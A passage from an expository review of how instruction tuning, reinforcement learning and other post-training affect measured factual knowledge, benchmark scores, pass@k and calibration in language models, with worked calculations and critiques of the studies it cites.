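The correction removes too little. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions with four options, then retakes the test without further training. By the assumption above, it knows the answers to 73.3% of the questions and guesses on the other 26.7%, getting a quarter of those right, or 6.7% of the test. On the second attempt it guesses again, and three quarters of the lucky answers become wrong. So 5% of all questions go from right to wrong, although the model is the same. The formula removes only 6.7% × 20% = 1.3%, and the remaining 3.7% would count as forgetting.

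The error comes from the factor of 20%, which is the model's error rate on the whole test, whereas its error rate when guessing is 75%. The formula would be right if the questions a model knows before training were unrelated to those it knows afterwards, but a model mostly keeps guessing on the same ones. For an unchanged model, the true share of chance losses is (1 − a)/k, while the formula gives (1 − a)²/(k − 1).

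| Accuracy, four options | True chance losses | Removed by the formula | Left over as "forgetting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The formula is exact only for a model that guesses on every question. Harmon and colleagues use this case to explain why a correction is needed.

Their worked example also contains an error. A model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with a raw loss of 10%, and they give the corrected loss as about 6%. Under their formula, chance accounts for 6.7% × 30% = 2%, so the corrected loss should be 8%.

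Guessing can also hide real losses. In the same example, the share of questions the model knows falls by 13.3 points, from 73.3% to 60%, but accuracy falls by only 10 points because the model still guesses a quarter of the lost answers correctly. The same effect appears in the results for OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained heavily on mathematics problems. Its corrected losses and gains were 28.8% and 4.2%, a net loss of 24.6 points, but the estimated share of questions it knew fell by 33.4 points, from 54.5% to 21.1%.

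In practice, chance seems to add less than the calculation suggests, because models often repeat their guesses. Harmon and colleagues included INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose latest training seems to have changed it very little. Its corrected losses were 1.3% and its gains 1.4%. If it had guessed afresh each time on four-option questions, we would expect about 3% of each. Their stricter count, which used only questions on which a model gave the same result in two separate runs, agreed closely with the corrected figures. Losses of 10 or 20 points are therefore mostly real changes in what the model answers. Losses of 2 or 3 points may come entirely from guessing, and weaker models probably have more noise because they guess more.

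### Which answers change

The table shows the corrected losses and gains, in percentage points, when Qwen 2.5 base models went through instruction tuning.

| Group of tests | 7 billion: lost | 7 billion: gained | 32 billion: lost | 32 billion: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| Language | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
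| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Logic | 8.4 | 14.6 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Common sense | 5.4 | 17.5 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | 4.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Mathematics, free answers | 2.6 | 18.7 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| All | 8.2 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

The models lost most in culture and knowledge and gained most in mathematics, with smaller gains in logic. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 followed the same pattern, losing 20.6 points and gaining 10.8 in knowledge, and losing 10.9 and gaining 17.0 in logic. Training on written-out reasoning strengthened the contrast. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained from the larger base model in the table, gained 54.8 points on free-answer mathematics but lost 15.7 in culture and 13.2 in knowledge.

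The names of the groups are misleading, so these results are weak evidence that instruction tuning trades facts for reasoning. "Culture" has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes two sets of factual questions, but also tests of counting the objects in a list and understanding short stories, neither of which depends much on stored facts. The losses in this group also vary erratically with model size, from 6.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 23.4 at 14 billion and 15.3 at 32 billion.

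The liberal arts group is a better test of factual recall, since it covers history, geography, law and similar subjects. The two Qwen models lost 5 to 7 points here, and gains offset nearly all of those losses. In science and technology, gains were about twice the losses. Neither result looks like the collapse that Khalil and Mourad found in Gemma 3.

The gains need similar caution because Harmon and colleagues tested the base and tuned models differently on MMLU, which supplies most of the questions in liberal arts, science and multiple-choice mathematics. The base models saw some solved examples and then answered directly, while the tuned models saw no examples but reasoned step by step before answering. Part of the gain in mathematics must come from this difference, since step-by-step reasoning helps most with calculations. Such reasoning may also have helped the tuned models recall some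 facts, which would hide part of their losses.

Larger models usually lost less. In the Qwen versions specialised in programming, losses from instruction tuning fell from 13.0 points at 3 billion parameters to 8.4 at 32 billion. The mix of training data also mattered. Models that had trained on a narrow range of problems, such as programming alone, lost more than those trained on many subjects, while supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did about equal harm. (Some reinforcement learning even raises factual recall, as the next section describes.)

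The size of the change in a model's weights was a poor guide to how much it lost. OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 both started from the tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Training changed OpenThinker's weights by 1.8% and OpenThinker3's by about 20%, relative to the size of the original weights, but OpenThinker lost 12.6 points and OpenThinker3 lost 8.4.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Some of the recorded losses come from answers in the wrong format. Besides the programming models that gave numbers instead of letters, Harmon and colleagues point to Qwen 2.5 Math Instruct, which lost 21.4 points overall and 23.7 in liberal arts. They found that it often didn't follow the instructions for how to answer and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. We can't infer from the lower scores that training in mathematics erased the model's knowledge of history.

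They tested how much such failures matter by having another language model read each response and pick out the answer, instead of searching for a fixed pattern such as "Answer: B". This reduced the losses of Qwen 2.5 Math Instruct, while the other results stayed broadly the same. The model picking out the answers was also given the correct ones, so its choices may have been too lenient. But that would have made losses look smaller, so the remaining losses are unlikely to be failures of format alone.

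The choice of prompt can also create apparent losses. Harmon and colleagues first tested Qwen's programming models, which had not been instruction-tuned, with the same chat prompt they used for tuned models. The programming models seemed to have forgotten a great deal compared with the general base models they came from, but many of their responses contained the answer inside computer code. Most of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included solved examples.

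### Why the results differ

Wu, Khan and colleagues found a loss in almost every pair. Khalil and Mourad found a severe loss in two pairs and a slight one in two others. Harmon and colleagues found both losses and gains, and the gains were often larger. The last two studies have no pair of models in common, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tests.

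The tests probably explain a good part of the difference. A model has to recall the number to state a lake's area, but a partial memory may be enough to choose among four options, some of which it can rule out by reasoning. Tuning could therefore make a fact much harder to produce but hardly any harder to recognise. If so, the Gemma 3 models might do nearly as well on multiple-choice history questions after tuning as before, though neither study tested this.

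The tuning itself also matters. Khalil and Mourad used the same questions and procedure for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but Gemma 2 lost 8 points and Gemma 3 lost 29. The base Gemma 3 answered more questions about areas correctly, so its score had further to fall. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the tuned Gemma 3 scored slightly below the tuned Gemma 2. Gemma 3's post-training must have done more harm, or its knowledge of areas was more fragile. Khalil and Mourad had only four pairs of models and no access to the training data, so they could not determine which.

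Results can even differ within a single tuning run. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on instruction data for ten passes and tested it on MMLU and a set of science questions after each pass. The scores first rose above those of the base model and later fell below them, all within a few percentage points. A researcher would have reported that instruction tuning improves a model's knowledge or that it reduces it, depending on whether they tested after one pass or ten. Researchers who compare released models see only the results at the point where each developer stopped tuning.

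### When there is no base model to test

All of these comparisons require the base model. OpenAI could report GPT-4's exam scores before and after post-training because it had both versions, but it never released the base model, so outsiders can't check the result or repeat the comparison with questions about obscure facts. Developers of most other leading commercial models haven't released their base versions either. Khalil and Mourad also list no base version for four of the tuned models they tested, so they couldn't estimate how much those models had lost through tuning.

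Testing the tuned model in several ways doesn't show how much the base model could recall. The larger Gemma 3 scored 59% through the chat format and 58% with a completion prompt. A tester without the base model could easily conclude from these similar scores that the model had learned only about 59% of the areas in pretraining, but its base version could state 88%.

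## When fine-tuning raises scores: better access, or practice for the test

Fine-tuning also turns many wrong answers into right ones. This may be because it improves access to what the base model learned, teaches the model something new, or only gives it practice at that kind of test. The higher score is a better measure of what the base model learned only if the gain comes from better access.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

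For several years, the most influential account held that fine-tuning mostly improves access. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while post-training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, fine-tuning should need only a few examples. They fine-tuned a Llama base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. On 300 new prompts, human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

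This is good evidence that a base model needs few examples to behave like an assistant. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the judges chose the answer they preferred. They didn't check facts against an answer key, so a helpful answer with a wrong date could still win. The experiment also can't rule out gains from much longer post-training.

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while words that carried facts usually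 ranked first.

These percentages probably overstate how similar the two models are in factual accuracy. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict from the words before them, so any two competent models would agree on many of them. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, which is enough to change several names and dates. The base model also had help, because it was continuing text that the chat model had begun.

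Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) were more critical in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They concluded that instruction tuning does not add knowledge or skills, that tuning with LoRA mostly teaches a model how to begin an answer and what style to use, and that training all the weights can degrade the model's knowledge.

A more recent experiment fits the idea that ordinary instruction data add little knowledge. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned base models with LoRA on about 123,000 examples, and in some runs shuffled, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in the instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 65.8% on MMLU both before tuning and after tuning on clean instructions, and 66.0% after tuning with every instruction altered. But the test prompt contained five solved examples, which already helped the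 base model with the format, so tuning had less to improve.

### How much a short prompt can bring out

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on growing numbers of examples and scored them on standard benchmarks rather than by which answers people liked. Performance kept rising as a power law of the number of examples, so each doubling multiplied it by about the same factor. With suitable post-training, the models also became much better at using new knowledge to answer questions that require combining several facts.

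Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both words with a quantity that researchers can estimate:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

The program includes everything someone adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. This version of the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for high scores on many tasks that would be very hard without the pretrained model. No one can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound.

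On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Recording which of Allen-Zhu and Li's 263 companies employs a person takes about 8 bits, so 4,358 bits could hold the employers of only about 540 people. A program that small can't contain the skill of solving these problems, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the weights.

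The same measurements show that a base model's abilities can be hard to access. SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with about 6 gigabytes of added material, roughly the size of the model. Its post-trained version reached 82.8% with hardly any added material. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes abilities from pretraining easier to access. However, the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The gains Raghavendra and colleagues found are compatible with this version of the hypothesis, because a small program can produce a high score that is still below the highest possible one.

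Fine-tuning can improve or worsen a model's access to information it already represents, depending on the task. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two kinds of judgment, using both probes and the models' own answers. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by 0.34 on average. (Sensitivity is the distance between the two classes in the model's judgments, in standard deviations.) When the models judged whether negated statements were true, probes did very well on every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. Both tasks test what a model makes of text in its prompt, so they don't measure recall of facts.

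### Reinforcement learning that improves recall

The clearest case of improved access to facts comes from Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*. They took three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them by reinforcement learning to answer short factual questions without writing out any reasoning. For each question, the model wrote five answers. A larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, compared each one with the answer key and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

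advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) / (standard deviation of the five rewards)

If one answer is right and four are wrong, the average score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right answer has an advantage of 2, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The table shows accuracy before and after this training.

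| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | OLMo 2, 7 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA, with many obscure subjects | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA, chosen to be very hard | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions left Llama at 29.5% on Natural Questions, so anyone who used QA fine-tuning to measure this model's knowledge would have missed many facts that reinforcement learning brought out. On PopQA, however, supervised fine-tuning took Qwen to 22.1%, almost the same as reinforcement learning.

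Yang and colleagues removed test questions whose answers the models could have learned in training. For each test question, they found the ten most similar training questions and had a language model judge whether any of them asked for the same fact. They dropped 310 of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions this way. Training on one question set also raised scores on the others, except SimpleQA, so the models are unlikely to have learned only patterns specific to one set.

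The marking may have exaggerated the gain. People checked the marking model's decisions on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. It had never accepted an answer that they considered wrong, but it had rejected 11 right answers from before training and 5 from after. Accuracy in this sample rose from 45% to 59% by the model's marks and from 56% to 64% by the human marks. With so few answers, the difference between a gain of 14 points and one of 8 could be chance. Still, it suggests that some of the improvement in the table came from models phrasing right answers more clearly. Yang and colleagues also note that answers became more definite and easier to judge.

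### Where the recovered answers came from

To find out whether the models had learned new facts or gained better access to facts they already had, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. Among questions whose most probable answer had been wrong, training corrected about 52% of those for which the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 samples. It also corrected 6 to 13% of those for which the right answer had never appeared. After training, the models answered as many questions in one or two tries as they had previously answered in 16 or 32. With 256 tries, the gap between the trained and untrained models was much smaller. The researchers' explanation is that training made unlikely right answers the most probable ones, without adding new facts.

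Most of the evidence supports this, because the training questions were about other facts and could not have supplied the missing answers. The results are harder to interpret when a fine-tuned model gave a correct answer that had never appeared in samples taken before fine-tuning. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128 samples, so the models had probably stored some of these facts but rarely produced them. Other correct answers may be lucky guesses, especially where a question has only a few plausible answers. The models could also have learned which answers are common, because removing repeated facts did not remove repeated answers.

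The most useful training questions were ones the models had seemed unable to answer. Training only on questions that the models never answered correctly in 128 samples, about 18% of the data, gave 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. Training on the same number of questions that the models usually answered correctly gave 31%. During training, the model occasionally produced a right answer to one of the hard questions, and the reward made it more likely to do so again.

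The failure on SimpleQA could mean the models had never learned the facts it tests, or that right answers were too rare for rewards to have an effect. Rare rewards can't be the whole explanation, because training on easier question sets, where rewards were more common, didn't help much with SimpleQA either. Most of those facts were probably missing or stored very weakly.

The models in this experiment had already been instruction-tuned, and Yang and colleagues did not test their base versions. Instruction tuning may have damaged the models' access to stored facts, which reinforcement learning then restored, or the base models may never have had that access. Either way, Llama's score of 30.2% before reinforcement learning greatly understated how many facts it had stored.

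### Questions that appear in both training and test

A model can also score well after QA fine-tuning because it memorised answers from the fine-tuning data. In *Question and Answer Test-Set Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked three popular question sets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, for overlap between training and test data. About 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training questions, and 60 to 70% of the test answers also appeared among the training answers. Models scored an average of 63 percentage points lower on questions they could not have memorised than on repeated ones.

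Suppose 30% of a test's questions also appear in the fine-tuning data, and a fine-tuned model answers 75% of these correctly but only 12% of the rest. Its overall score is 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 12 = 30.9%. It could have learned more than two thirds of its correct answers in fine-tuning. A researcher who took 30.9% as the share of facts the model learned in pretraining could be overestimating that share by a factor of more than two.

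The early T5 results have this problem, because Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned and tested the model on these question sets. Its score on new questions is safer evidence, but we can't simply discard its answers to the repeated questions, since pretraining may also have taught it some of those facts.

Removing exact duplicates is not enough, because two differently worded questions can ask for the same fact. Repeated answers are a subtler problem. A model that often saw "London" as an answer in training may give that answer to an unfamiliar question about a place and sometimes be right.

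### Practising the kind of test

A model can also gain from practice without seeing any of the test questions or answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test in deciding how to train a model. Developers may add instruction data to the pretraining text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the mixture of documents that gives the best benchmark results. Although this is not cheating, it makes base models hard to compare because some have had far more practice than others.

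They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × (1 if trained after November 2023, otherwise 0)

Compute is the amount of calculation used in pretraining, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

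Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model went through the data three times.

| Test | Newer models' advantage as released | Size of the gap after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
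| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge, by letter | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, by letter | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU Pro, a harder version with ten options | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Hardest problems from MATH | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

On the first four tests, the newer models' advantage shrank until it was small enough to be chance. Older models improved a lot, some from the level of random guessing, while newer ones improved little. To check the method, the researchers took only older models and gave some of them extra practice. This created an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving all the models the same further fine-tuning reduced both advantages to 0.6 points.

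The format of the questions explains much of the difference on tests of knowledge. When the researchers scored MMLU by answer text instead of by letter, newer models had an advantage of only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Their advantages on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, 0.1 and 1.2 points, were not significant either. For a given amount of compute, newer models had learned to handle lettered options better, but there was little sign that they knew more. They could still know more in total, since many of them used more compute.

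Practice also changed comparisons between families of models. Before fine-tuning, all the Pythia models, an older family trained on text with few test-like questions, scored at chance on MMLU, while the Qwen 1.5 models seemed far better for their compute. Afterwards, both families and Llama 2 followed nearly the same curve of score against compute. Across all 56 models, fine-tuning moved a model 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking on average, and 16 at most.

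### What equal practice can't correct

Giving every model the same fine-tuning makes comparisons between them fairer, but it doesn't give an absolute measure of what any of them learned in pretraining. A model fine-tuned on 600,000 mathematics problems learns some mathematics from them. If its score rises from 10% to 40%, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from better access to what it already knew and how much from new skill.

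The method also assumes that practice eventually stops helping. If one model has already seen a million practice questions and another has seen none, giving each 100,000 more makes them equally prepared only if that is enough to bring both near their limit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that older models did catch up, which is some evidence that the practice was sufficient. But this argument is partly circular, because equal scores are both the evidence that the method worked and the result it is supposed to establish.

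Practice material also has to resemble the test. Most of the multiple-choice practice questions had four options, so the models had little experience with the letters E to J, which MMLU Pro also uses. When the researchers cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the gap after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The mathematics practice contained few of the typeset formulas common in MATH, which may explain why the gap on that test hardly changed.

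Giving both models the same practice also cannot remove answers a model has memorised. If one model's pretraining text included the test questions, that model will still have an unfair advantage. Memorisation was probably not the main cause here, since the advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag appeared only when the researchers changed the format.

Fine-tuning can also harm some models more than others. With the standard learning rate, accuracy fell for the Qwen 2 models and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained in 2024, so the researchers used a lower rate for them. In a separate check on MMLU, they gave newer models the best of five learning rates and left the older models' rates unchanged. This changed the difference by only about one point, so uneven harm probably doesn't explain the result. Uneven harm is a greater risk when comparing just two models, because damage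 to one could decide which scores higher.

### Pretraining progress that prompts don't show

Despite these limits, fine-tuning can reveal differences between base models that prompting does not. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) studied copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo saved at different points in pretraining. They tested each copy with four solved examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned it and tested it again. For general benchmarks such as HellaSwag, they fine-tuned it on a broad mixture of instructions. For specific tasks such as MNLI, they fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of the task.

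On HellaSwag, the base model improved during pretraining, and instruction tuning brought no further gain. On MNLI, which asks how one sentence bears on the truth of another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, checkpoints from later in pretraining scored higher than earlier ones, until the improvement levelled off at about 424,000 training steps. Someone who had only prompted the base model would have concluded that pretraining did not help with this task.

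Sun and Dredze conclude that the model was improving in a way that showed only after fine-tuning. But later copies may instead have been better at learning the task from 6,000 examples, and comparing scores before and after fine-tuning can't separate these explanations. Different fine-tuning data may partly explain the contrast with HellaSwag. The saved copies also came from a single small model, and MNLI tests language understanding more than knowledge of facts.

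Practice also lowered the scale at which older models began to score above chance on MMLU in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Without practice, they did so only at about the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at the scale of the 410-million-parameter version. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models may therefore have been developing in smaller ones that could not yet handle the test.

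### One attempt or hundreds

The question of access is most disputed for reasoning, where reinforcement learning has produced large gains. Much of the debate concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then average this quantity over all the problems:

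1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two are correct. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them include no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

A model can have a higher pass@1 than another and a much lower pass@64. For example, a base model might have a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it might have a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the others.

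| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such crossings in real models. On tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, could widen that range.

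One objection is that some successes over many attempts are lucky guesses, as with factual questions. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this stricter measure, the trained models kept their advantage even with many attempts. But guessing can't explain all of the original result, because a program that passes a set of tests is much harder to guess than a number.

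Another reply is that the training in these comparisons was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Repeated failure can't prove that the starting model had no chance of success, but if it fails hundreds of times and the trained model succeeds regularly, it is less informative to say that training only improved access.

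Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They controlled the pretraining data and used artificial reasoning problems, much as Allen-Zhu and Li did for facts. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On problems the model had already mastered, it mainly improved the first attempt. Different studies may therefore have reached opposite conclusions because their problems differed in how hard they were for the base model.

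In 2026, Yang and colleagues said the limits of reinforcement learning for reasoning were still debated. Their results on factual recall fit improved access better, since the gap narrowed with many attempts and a new fact, unlike a new line of reasoning, can't be worked out from what the model already knows. For reasoning, a large gain on the first attempt fits either explanation. To tell which applies, an evaluator has to give the base model many attempts too and check how it reached its right answers.

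## Confidence, hedging and refusal after fine-tuning

A model's score on factual questions also depends on how many it tries to answer. Post-training can make a model bolder or more cautious without teaching it any facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how much willingness to answer matters by giving four commercial models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first without further instructions and then with an instruction never to abstain. The shares of wrong and blank answers below are calculated from two scores they report, so rounding may put them off by a point.

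| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Right when told never to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the questions blank and scored 37%, 12 points below GPT-5. When both models had to guess, the gap shrank to 4 points. The researchers used default settings and did not mean to rank the models, but Claude's first score leaves out about a fifth of the right answers it could give.

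### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines as follows. A tester sorts N answers into groups B₁, …, B_M by confidence, then compares the accuracy of each group with its average confidence:

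ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and fine-tuning raises its confidence without changing any of its answers.

| Questions | Right answers | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 (90%) | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 12 (60%) | 60% | 85% |
| 40 | 4 (10%) | 10% | 55% |

The model gets 52 questions right both before and after fine-tuning, but its ECE rises from zero to 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.266. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 50%, it declines 40 questions before fine-tuning and none afterwards.

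A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that a model's confidence is higher on the answers it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A model that is 52% confident in every answer and right 52% of the time has an ECE of zero.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but clearly less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only the probabilities of the letters A to D, whereas a model answering freely can spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and many other wordings of the same answer.

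In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. They gave each model five solved examples and a question, sampled 50 answers and grouped those that meant the same. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

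Nakkiran and colleagues attribute base models' calibration to the pretraining objective. If a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree, it could predict text better by lowering the probability of its most common answer on such questions. Pretraining should already have made any improvement that is this easy to learn. The model can make this correction only if it can predict, before its first word, how its answers will be distributed. This condition failed when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems before answering, and they became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the three steps in their argument, so its main support is experimental.

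The argument also applies to supervised fine-tuning, which likewise trains a model to predict given text, but not to reinforcement learning or training on people's preferences. In one family of Mistral models, the base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the version with further preference training. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar pattern in four families of open models. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 points wider after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.034, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 that had been through reinforcement learning. However, the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test.

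Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions are less consistent. Across six pairs, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%, and that the chat format raised ECE by a further 2.74%. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) also found worse calibration on many measures. But in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), tuning worsened calibration in five of eight pairs and improved it in three, including the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, whose ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085. That test calculated confidence from the probability of the exact words the model produced, so a base model's confidence may look low only because its probability is split among different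 wordings of the same answer.

An overconfident model may still have information about which answers are doubtful. Moon cites a 2022 study in which preference-trained models looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. Changing the temperature spreads out or concentrates the probabilities but leaves the most probable token the same, so it can correct calibration on a multiple-choice test without changing the score.

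The main consequence for measuring knowledge is that, after preference training, agreement among repeated samples may be much weaker evidence that an answer is right. If 35 of 50 samples from a calibrated base model agree, the answer has about a 70% chance of being right.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to decline questions. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on answerable questions mixed with ones that have no definite answer, such as which stock will do best over the next ten years. The models became much better at telling the two kinds apart, but answered slightly fewer of the answerable questions correctly. The lower accuracy may come from unnecessary hedging or from other effects of fine-tuning, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

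Raw accuracy is the share of questions a model attempts multiplied by its accuracy on those attempts. A model that declines the questions on which its confidence is lowest attempts fewer questions and answers a larger share of them correctly, but its raw accuracy can't rise.

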